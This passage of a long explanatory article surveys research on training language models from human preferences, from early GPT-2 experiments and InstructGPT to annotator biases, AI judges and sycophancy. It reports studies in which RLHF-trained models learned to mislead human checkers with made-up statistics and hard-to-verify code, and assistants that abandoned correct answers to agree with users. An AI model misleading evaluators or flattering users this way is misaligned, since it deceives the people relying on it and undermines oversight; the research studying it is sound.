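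In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue passages from novels in one of two styles, either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. They had no example continuations in these styles. For each style, annotators picked the best of four continuations about 5,000 times.

They tested each policy on 1,024 new passages. Three annotators judged each comparison, and the majority decided. The policies beat the model they had started from on 88% of passages for positive text and 86% for descriptive text, even though that model had already trained on novels and wrote fluently. In one passage, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The starting model had them introduce themselves or ask for an officer. After training on comparisons, the model had the constable stand up and smile, clearly glad to see them.

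Collecting 20,000 human choices instead of 5,000 made almost no difference. The source of the reward mattered much more. A policy trained on the Amazon-review classifier lost to one trained on human choices on 77% of passages, so praise for a product is evidently a poor guide to what readers consider a happy scene in a novel.

Ziegler and colleagues used the same pool of annotators to supply the training choices and judge the results, a practice they call perilous. The win rates show that the policy learned these annotators' tastes, which other readers might not share. In the style experiments, the team also did not compare the policy with one trained on demonstrations. They did in the summarisation experiments, but annotators there favoured summaries that copied text from the original.

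### Summarising Reddit posts

Reddit users often add a short summary to a long post. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) used about 123,000 of these posts and their summaries as demonstrations. It then collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries, trained a reward model on them and trained the policy with PPO.

Annotators compared each model's summaries with the ones the posters had written. They preferred the model's summary 43% of the time when the model had about 13 billion parameters and was trained only on demonstrations, and 61% of the time when the model was a tenth of that size but was also trained on comparisons. A model that imitated the posters perfectly would be preferred half the time, so the comparisons taught the smaller model to write summaries that annotators liked better than the ones it had first learned to imitate.

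Some of the improvement came from length, because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training for models with 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, annotators still preferred summaries from the larger comparison-trained model to the posters' own about 65% of the time.

Annotators also rated the summaries from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Every model scored high on coherence, including those not trained on comparisons. Training on comparisons improved coverage most, meaning how much of the important information a summary included. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons received the top overall rating for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for its supervised counterpart and 23% for the posters' own summaries.

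The improvement carried over to news articles, which neither model had trained on. The comparison-trained model averaged 5.25 out of 7, and its supervised counterpart averaged 4.41. A model of the same size trained on news summaries averaged 5.40, and its summaries were nearly twice as long.

However, the posters' summaries varied in quality, while the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work. The researchers say they could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations. Their experiment therefore shows that comparisons improve on imitating ordinary examples, but not how well a model would do by imitating excellent ones.

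*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) suggests that better examples can make a large difference. People wrote comments on 100 summaries, a language model rewrote the summaries to follow the comments, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on selected rewrites. Its summaries won 51% of the time against summaries written by people, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries and 35% for InstructGPT. The fine-tuning was imitation, but people's comments had already improved the examples the model imitated.

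### InstructGPT

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with several other models built from the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3:

| Rival model | Training beyond GPT-3 | How often annotators preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt | None | 71% |
| T0 version | About a million examples from public language tasks | 79% |
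| FLAN version | About a million examples from public language tasks | 78% |
| Supervised model | Annotators' demonstrations | 73% |

The last row comes closest to isolating the effect of comparisons, because both models learned from the same demonstrations. Those demonstrations had already made the supervised model better than GPT-3. The weak results for T0 and FLAN show that the choice of examples matters more than their number. Both collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to grade automatically, such as classification, whereas customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

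InstructGPT also had more human data and computation than the supervised model. The comparisons covered about two and a half times as many prompts as the demonstrations, and the complete training run took about 12 times as much computation as the supervised one. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test what the same resources would have achieved with more demonstrations. But they chose the version of the supervised model that the reward model scored highest, so it had already benefited a little from comparisons.

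Annotators who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. The researchers also divided annotators into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. These models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, only slightly below their 72.4% accuracy for the groups they were trained on.

Two better-known results don't separate the effect of comparisons from that of demonstrations, because InstructGPT was trained on both and the original GPT-3 on neither. Annotators preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

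In the 2026 experiments with newer models described earlier, Ackermann and colleagues also found a large gain over supervised fine-tuning, though an AI model judged the responses.

### Rejected responses

One possible reason for the gain is that a comparison includes a response to avoid. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much this helps. For each task, they trained one model to imitate the better response in every pair and another to score the better response above the worse one. They then measured how often each model picked the better response in new pairs. The imitating model picked the response to whose tokens it assigned a higher average probability. They repeated this for models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

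The model trained on comparisons did much better than the one trained on good examples when quality was a matter of degree, as in choosing the better summary or the most sensible continuation of an event. Its advantage was often greater at larger model sizes. The two methods did about equally well when responses were either right or wrong, as with code that had to pass tests.

Askell and colleagues attribute the difference to the examples available for imitation. If responses range from poor to excellent, a developer who trains only on examples must choose between a few excellent ones and many mediocre ones. With comparisons, even two mediocre responses can be useful, because one is better than the other. But if every correct program is equally good, the developer can use them all as examples, and the incorrect programs add little.

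The experiment measured how well models recognise good responses, not how well they write them. It may also favour the comparison-trained models, since they had practised the task it tested.

A bad example is useful only if it reflects a real judgement. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) analysed a method that labels each demonstration as chosen and the model's own response as rejected, without anyone comparing them. They proved that, for a simplified version of the method, the average update is the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Lowering the probability of every response in proportion to how often the model gives it has no effect on average, because the probabilities must add up to one. An annotator's rejection differs because it depends on the response's quality.

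### Whole replies and single tokens

In comparisons, people also judge complete replies, whereas supervised fine-tuning adds up a separate penalty for each token. If the demonstration says "Antibiotics do not treat colds" and the model writes "Antibiotics treat colds", omitting two words reverses the advice. A harmless change of wording elsewhere in the reply could add just as much to the penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* also argues that imitation can fall short because its training objective does not distinguish a made-up fact from a different choice of synonym.

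The study's reward models did detect such errors. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. The supervised model's token probabilities were a much poorer guide to quality. For pairs of summaries written by the comparison-trained policy, they matched annotators' preferences no more than half the time, compared with 62% for the reward models. Making the supervised model larger did not reliably improve the match.

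To isolate this effect more carefully, Swamy and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model from the same starting network on the same comparisons. The first scored the whole response directly, while the second added up the log-probabilities of its tokens, as a policy does. The first predicted new choices more accurately and was better at picking the best of several responses.

### The model's own mistakes

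During supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts the next token of a reply that someone else wrote. When it answers a user, it continues its own text, and an early mistake can lead it into situations that the demonstrations never covered. Reinforcement learning trains it on its own replies, including the bad ones.

Swamy and colleagues tested the value of such practice on Reddit summaries, using small open models from the Pythia family. They trained some models with DPO on a fixed set of human comparisons. For others, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. Both versions used the same starting model, algorithm and number of training steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the version trained on its own summaries had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points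 higher. The gap stayed about the same when they used less of the human data.

This is surprising because the second version's reward model was trained on the same comparisons, with no additional human judgements. Swamy and colleagues proved that both methods produce the same policy if reward models and policies can represent the same scores and training finds the exact optimum.

Practice on the model's own mistakes doesn't fully explain the gap. A robot that drifts off course can learn to steer back, but a language model can't delete a token it has already written. It can still correct itself in later text, as models that reason at length often do. The researchers also gave the policy more practice by nearly tripling the number of prompts for which it wrote responses and the reward model ranked them, but the win rate hardly changed.

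### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues argue that the gap arises because judging a response is easier than writing one. In their maze example, a model can judge a route just by checking that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, but to produce a route it has to know which way to turn at every point.

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones. If judging responses is simpler than writing them, a limited set of comparisons may be enough to train a good judge but not enough to train a good writer directly. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to score well with that judge, which excludes many policies that fit the comparisons but follow no simple standard of quality.

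Several results support this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. If the explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and the researchers tested this in two ways.

They first asked for two-word summaries. Writing so little requires hardly any planning, so it should be about as easy as judging. With these short summaries, training on the model's own output raised the win rate by only about one percentage point.

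They then replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a person's summary appear in the same order in the model's. To predict this score, a reward model would have to predict the person's summary, and a model that could do that could write the summary itself. With ROUGE-L, the extra stage did not improve the score, though another pass of ordinary DPO still raised it slightly.

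On this account, reinforcement learning should beat direct training when good responses are easier to recognise than to produce and the data are too limited to show the best response to every prompt. With unlimited data, the advantage should disappear. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to be larger for long tasks that require planning, but they did not test such tasks.

Their experiments compare two ways of using preferences, so they don't directly test preferences against demonstrations. They also measure what is easy for a neural network, which may differ from what is easy for a person. But a similar argument applies to people. An annotator who could not write a good summary of a legal dispute may still notice that one of two summaries leaves out the verdict.

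### Can a thousand good examples be enough?

*LIMA* (2023) makes the best-known case for relying on demonstrations. It fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 prompts and responses, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. The prompts covered many subjects, while the responses all followed the style of a helpful assistant. Some responses came from question-and-answer forums, and people wrote others for the project.

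The study proposes the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from predicting ordinary text, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use when talking to users. If so, a small, consistent set of examples should be enough to teach the format. This is close to OpenAI's view that InstructGPT's training mostly "unlocked" what GPT-3 could already do.

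Later studies partly support the hypothesis. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews work that compared the next-token probabilities of base models and their chat versions. Much of the difference was in a narrow set of style-related tokens. But the paper's own experiments suggest that reasoning ability is less superficial, so the hypothesis may fit ordinary chat better than difficult problems.

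Comparisons can be useful even if the hypothesis is right, because the hypothesis concerns where a model's abilities come from, not how best to teach the model when to use them. A base model can write both of the antibiotic replies discussed earlier, so it needs no new medical knowledge to choose the sound one. But a thousand examples may teach it the tone of a helpful assistant without teaching it to correct a user's mistaken assumption.

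InstructGPT is also evidence against stopping at demonstrations. Its supervised baseline was trained on 13 times as many prompts as LIMA, yet annotators preferred the version also trained on comparisons 73% of the time. This evidence isn't decisive, because LIMA's examples may have been better and it started from a different base model. A more direct test would be to train LIMA itself on comparisons and measure how much it improves.

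### Less varied answers

Most of these experiments judged one response at a time, so they could not detect whether a model repeated itself from one response to the next. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had each model always choose its most probable next token in the main evaluations, so a model that could write only one good summary of a post would not have scored lower for it.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Robert Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reports that models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar prompts better than models trained only on demonstrations, but gave less varied responses. *PRISM* (2026) reports that models trained this way still tend to concentrate on a few familiar kinds of answer.

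The formula for the best policy does not make this inevitable. If two responses have the same reward score, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If the reference model gave three jokes with the same score probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the jokes should keep those probabilities.

But annotators may not score equally good jokes equally. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes "typicality bias", a tendency to prefer familiar text to unusual alternatives, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a cause of repetitive output. Suppose this bias adds α log π_ref(y | x) to a response's score, where a larger α means a stronger taste for text that the reference model finds likely. The best policy then becomes:

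π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be divided by their sum. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 3. The probabilities of the three jokes change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 78%, 17% and 5%, although the jokes are equally funny. A smaller β makes the effect stronger.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no further training. The user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as asking for many answers at once, or slightly worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, it raised Llama 8B's coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking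 for a list, and little from the stated probabilities.

Less variety isn't a loss when a user asks for the capital of France, because the answer should be the same every time. It matters more when a user wants ideas for a story, or asks a model to attempt a difficult problem many times in the hope that one attempt will succeed.

### Calibration and other costs

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers to which it gives a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) says that models trained only to predict text are often well calibrated, but that RLHF may undo this by shifting probability towards answers that were already likely.

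The same formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a calibrated reference model assigns 70% probability to one answer and 30% to another, and the reward model scores the more likely answer one point higher. At β = 0.2, the best policy gives the more likely answer a probability of 99.7%. If the reward model favours the more likely answer in every such case, the policy will still be right only 70% of the time. It gives the best available answer more often, but its probabilities no longer show how uncertain that answer is.

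Ouyang and colleagues found another drawback, which they call an alignment tax. After reinforcement learning on customers' prompts, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers reduced these declines by mixing the original kind of text prediction into the training, and annotators liked the resulting model about as much as the one trained without it. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward without fully restoring the test scores.

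### Using preferences earlier

Developers can also use preferences before the usual comparison stage. Askell and colleagues first trained reward models on millions of pairs from public websites, including Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that editors had quickly reversed. This helped the reward models learn more from small sets of task-specific comparisons, some with only 500 pairs. Website votes are a rough guide to quality, but they cost far less than paid comparisons.

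*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) applied the idea to the language model itself. In the most successful method, an automatic scorer marked each piece of training text as good or bad, and the model learned to predict the text given its mark. When asked for text marked as good, the model produced much less offensive language than one with ordinary training. Marking the text from the start also worked better than correcting a finished model. However, the scores came from classifiers and fixed rules, so the study supports using preferences early but doesn't measure the value of human comparisons.

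### Human comparisons alongside verifiable rewards

By 2026, verifiable rewards had taken over much of the training for mathematics and coding. They suit these subjects for the reason Swamy and colleagues give, that running a program's tests is far easier than writing the program. Developers also don't have to train the judge, so annotators' mistakes can't affect it.

Askell and colleagues' results from 2021 fit this division of labour. Comparisons added little when code was simply right or wrong, which is where automatic checks work best. But the researchers pointed out that code quality is a matter of degree. Two programs can pass the same tests even though one is much easier to read and maintain, and a comparison can record that difference.

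Many requests can't be checked this way. In OpenAI's 2022 sample of customers' prompts, about 57% asked for open-ended writing or ideas, a share that may have changed since. Comparisons remain a natural source of reward for these requests, although an AI model often makes the comparisons instead of a person. Developers can also combine such checks with comparisons, as DeepSeek did for R1.

Preference training can make a model's answers less varied, and the model may then gain less from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics and code. Such reinforcement learning depends on varied attempts, because if every attempt is a version of the same wrong solution, they all fail the check and the model learns nothing about what would work. *PRISM* describes a way to make a model produce several distinct kinds of correct answer on demand. In mathematics and coding experiments, this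 kept the model's attempts varied during reinforcement learning, while models that started from ordinary supervised fine-tuning became repetitive.

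## When do annotators prefer the worse response?

An annotator working in good faith can still choose a response that a more careful reader would reject. The reward model learns from that choice as it does from any other. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But if many annotators make the same mistake, training teaches the policy to produce whatever misled them.

### Summaries that copied the original

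Ziegler and colleagues ran into this problem in 2019, when they used about 60,000 annotator choices to train GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, although nothing in its design made it do so.

Three annotators voted on each item, and they preferred the model's summary to one written by a person for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. These figures worried the researchers, who concluded that annotators were judging a different kind of quality from the one the model was meant to learn. Annotators also preferred a summary made of the text's first three sentences to the trained model's summary for 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

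One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccurate or repetitive summaries, but not copied ones. GPT-2 already copied some of the time, and its copied summaries tended to be accurate, so annotators' choices would have rewarded the habit. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and counted those that made only claims the original supported:

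| Training | Accurate summaries of Reddit posts | Accurate summaries of news |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| People's summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Annotators' choices | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| People's summaries, then annotators' choices | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The models trained on human-written summaries paraphrased more, but they often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that changed the meaning. Annotators who preferred a copied summary to one of these paraphrases were often right. They chose the copying model over the model trained on both human-written summaries and preference comparisons for 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles.

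Annotators also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, and accuracy doesn't explain this preference. Ziegler and colleagues think some annotators mainly looked for copying as a quick check. Seeing that a sentence appears in the article takes much less time than deciding whether a paraphrase is faithful. The researchers didn't catch the habit in time, partly because they were collecting choices continuously during training.

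The model was somewhat selective about what it copied. It began its summary with the first three words of the post 28% of the time overall, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so the model may not have learned this from annotators.

OpenAI's researchers responded by working more closely with annotators on their next summarisation project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They gave annotators detailed instructions, answered their questions and sent them regular feedback on their choices. Annotators then agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. In the 2019 project, annotators had agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with each other. The new project also used better models and had annotators compare pairs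 of summaries instead of sets of four, so closer supervision may not explain all of the improvement.

### Long answers and confident ones

A response can also win because it is long. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues concluded from experiments on three datasets that RLHF relies to a surprising extent on making responses longer. Reward models can exaggerate a preference for longer responses, but some of that preference comes from people. Kabir and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers written by people. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports that people in this study preferred ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

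Instructions alone may not prevent this, since HelpSteer3's annotators often mentioned length even though their guidelines discouraged it.

A confident tone is harder to correct for, because it affects whether annotators notice errors. Hosking and colleagues gave several models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the subject, or with authority. The models summarised news, described products and explained how to do things. Paid annotators marked the errors they saw, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

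The annotators missed many factual errors, and missed more in confident responses. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The annotators apparently took hesitation as a sign of error. The researchers acknowledge that their own judgements may also be biased, but they had much more time to check.

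Another experiment measured how much each kind of error lowered a response's overall rating. One group of annotators rated 900 responses from 1 to 5, and a different group marked the errors in them. Refusals of reasonable requests lowered ratings the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's material lowered them much less. An annotator can see a refusal immediately, but may have to look something up to find a false statement.

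Responses that annotators considered more assertive tended to receive higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high ratings, because good answers may also sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses received similar ratings. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality, because the models differed in other ways too.

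Asking annotators about each kind of error separately, instead of asking which response is better, helped less than one might hope. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a response that belonged to a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and more self-contradiction, although moving a response to another prompt changes neither. The researchers suspect that annotators formed a first impression of the whole response and let it influence their other answers.

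Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained annotators with an incentive to be accurate, or combining several people's judgements carefully. A simple majority vote isn't enough when people share a bias. Suppose 30% of annotators check the medical claim in the antibiotic example and choose Reply B, the sound one. The other 70% judge by tone, and four in five of them choose the more confident Reply A. Reply A then wins 56% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it 0.24 higher.

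Asking more people makes the result worse. A majority of three such annotators would choose Reply A 59% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 89% of the time. Getting a larger share of annotators to check the claim works much better, and Reply B gets the higher score once more than 37.5% of them do.

### Finding biases in a set of choices

Researchers can test whether annotators favor longer or more confident responses only if they think of it first. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead uses software to find recurring differences between chosen and rejected responses and describe them in words. Across seven datasets, a small number of these differences accounted for most of what an ordinary reward model could predict about people's choices.

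Different groups preferred different features in a response. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, while Anthropic's annotators tended to choose against them. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples made models trained on the data safer without making them worse at other tasks.

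*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a related method that condenses a set of choices into a short list of written principles and uses AI annotators to test them. If the list for an existing dataset included "choose the longer response", a developer could change the instructions before collecting more data.

*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods, recommends giving annotators clear guidelines and asking them to write down their reasons to reduce bias. Hosking and colleagues doubt that written reasons can fully reveal a bias, since people often don't know what influenced them. An annotator who trusted Reply A because it sounded confident would probably write that it was "clear" or "accurate". Annotators may also not notice that they prefer a reply because it agrees with their beliefs.

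### Errors that survive checking

Annotators in these studies may have missed errors because they hardly looked for them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied people who did try to check, with limited time and a bonus for being right.

In the researchers' reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for it. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO, using two different reward models in separate runs. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from about 39,000 Chatbot Arena preference comparisons.

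In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to difficult problems. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people checked programs, which was typically by writing two or three simple tests. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. It counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. The reward correlated with people's judgements almost as well as one person's judgements correlated with another's (0.59 against 0.63).

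The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

The training barely improved the models' true accuracy, but people judged their work correct more often:

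| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Annotators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Two easy programming tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its increases come from changes in how the model presented its mistakes. Careless checking does not explain the increases, because readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

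Before training, the reading model's arguments often started by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, and people easily noticed. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it used made-up economic statistics to support a wrong answer about academic publishing, and an annotator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

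The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. People had to rely on their own tests to judge it, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, accuracy improved and people accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after RLHF. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, taught the models to mislead people. The researchers also tried to detect the RLHF model's wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. It did little better than guessing, although a similar probe had almost perfectly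 identified bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

### Objections to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code and argue that much of the effect may come from an unrealistic set-up. In the reading task, both reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument during training, but not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. This is like asking annotators to choose between the antibiotic replies without knowing that viruses cause colds.

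The policy also saw very little of the passage, because the software cut it off after fewer than 500 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to determine the answer. A policy that can't find the right answer can still get more reward by arguing better for a guess. When the critics repeated the original training, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

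They then retrained with the full passage, using the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text explains most of the gain. But in their repeat of the original experiment, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It no longer fell with the newer model and shortened passages, so the model or the reasoning must have made some difference too.

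Wen and colleagues told the critics that withholding the passage was deliberate, because real annotators often lack the time to check a long text. The critics reply that the paper never mentions this choice. Withholding the passage also doesn't match the paper's own experiment, in which people could consult it.

The programming result withstands these objections better, but it is still uncertain. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. The reward also came from two tests rather than from people's choices, so the result shows what can happen when a reward imitates people's shortcuts, but doesn't directly show what happens when a model is trained on those choices.

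Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with people, and they retrained the model in only one of the three settings. The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still stands, but it is uncertain how often this would happen in ordinary RLHF, where the reward model and policy usually see the whole prompt. The critics agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

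### Critiques written by models

If annotators miss errors because checking takes too long, another model can do some of the checking. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) describes a model trained to point out flaws in summaries. Its critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some in summaries that people had written to mislead.

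OpenAI later applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) report that annotators preferred a critic model's critiques to those written by people 63% of the time when the code contained mistakes a language model had made naturally. But the critic invented some bugs, which could lead an annotator to reject a correct program. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

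Critiques address the fault in the programming experiment well, because a critic can suggest an unusual input that the annotator would not have thought to test. They are less obviously useful when the annotator can't verify them either. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on helping annotators has not tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors, and name Saunders and colleagues as an exception.

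### AI judges in place of annotators

With AI feedback, a model, rather than a person, chooses between responses. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) had a model compare responses for harmlessness using a list of written principles, while people still compared them for helpfulness. *RLAIF* (Lee et al., 2023) compared AI and human feedback on summarization. Compared with a supervised model's summaries, people preferred those from the policy trained on AI choices 71% of the time and those from the policy trained on human choices 73% of the time.

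An AI judge can have some of the same biases as people, although it doesn't get tired or hurry to finish a batch and can read a long passage in seconds. According to *DesignTaste* (2026), a test of AI-generated visual design, Zheng and colleagues analysed three biases in AI judges in 2023: favouring a response because of its position, favouring longer responses, and favouring the judge's own writing. Replacing annotators with a model that also favours long answers would not remove that bias.

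AI judges can do well when the better response is fairly clear, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on RewardBench 2, but they do much worse on comparisons that are hard even for experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals would be preferred by experienced researchers. These comparisons have no known right answer, so the benchmark counts a model as correct when its choice matches a researcher's.

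Reliable human choices were difficult to collect. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers assigned to each group of three proposals. At first, two researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Discussion alone didn't help, as agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 49% afterwards. Among judgements that researchers held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but those judgements made up fewer than a fifth of the total. Requiring the two scores to differ by at least two points out of five raised agreement further, to 83%, but left only about 19 comparisons between proposals from the same group.

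Recordings of the discussions show that in 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can correct. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about how AI systems would behave or whether a technique would work. In another 21%, they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, and more careful reading would not settle either of these last two kinds of disagreement.

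The final benchmark has 92 pairs, including many that compare proposals from different groups. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. In August 2026, the best AI judge, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of them, and nearly all the others scored close enough to 50% that they may have done no better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The gap between the best model and the researchers is more credible, although all the labels come from ten people who may not be typical of the field.

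Fable 5 did better when it reasoned for longer, rising from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. Giving models the written rubric that the researchers had used also seemed to help. In a separate test of five models, the rubric raised Fable 5 from 46% to 60% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 40% to 55%, but the other three gained five points or less. Adding examples of researchers' past choices helped some models and hurt others. Models often used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked, instead of learning what makes a proposal good.

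The judges also had biases that the rubric did not remove. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite an instruction in the rubric not to focus on this. For pairs written in answer to the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied on how well the proposals answered it. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

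## Why does preference training encourage flattery and agreement?

In the antibiotics example, Reply A accepts the user's mistaken assumption and Reply B corrects it. An annotator may choose Reply A because they miss the error or because agreement seems more helpful or polite.

Sycophancy means sacrificing accuracy or sound judgement to agree with or flatter the user. Reply A isn't necessarily sycophantic, since a model that had learned the wrong medical fact would give everyone the same advice. Researchers separate the two cases by asking a question with and without the user's opinion. If a model correctly says that antibiotics don't treat colds, but tells a user who assumes they do how many days to take them, the user's belief has changed its answer.

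In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested five assistants from 2023 in this way. GPT-4 correctly named hydrogen as the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate, but when the user tentatively suggested nitrogen, it agreed. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered one assistant's accuracy by up to 27%. When a user questioned correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it.

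Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, but that alone doesn't show that the feedback made them sycophantic.

### What people's choices reward

To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more concise or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted the annotator's choice from these features:

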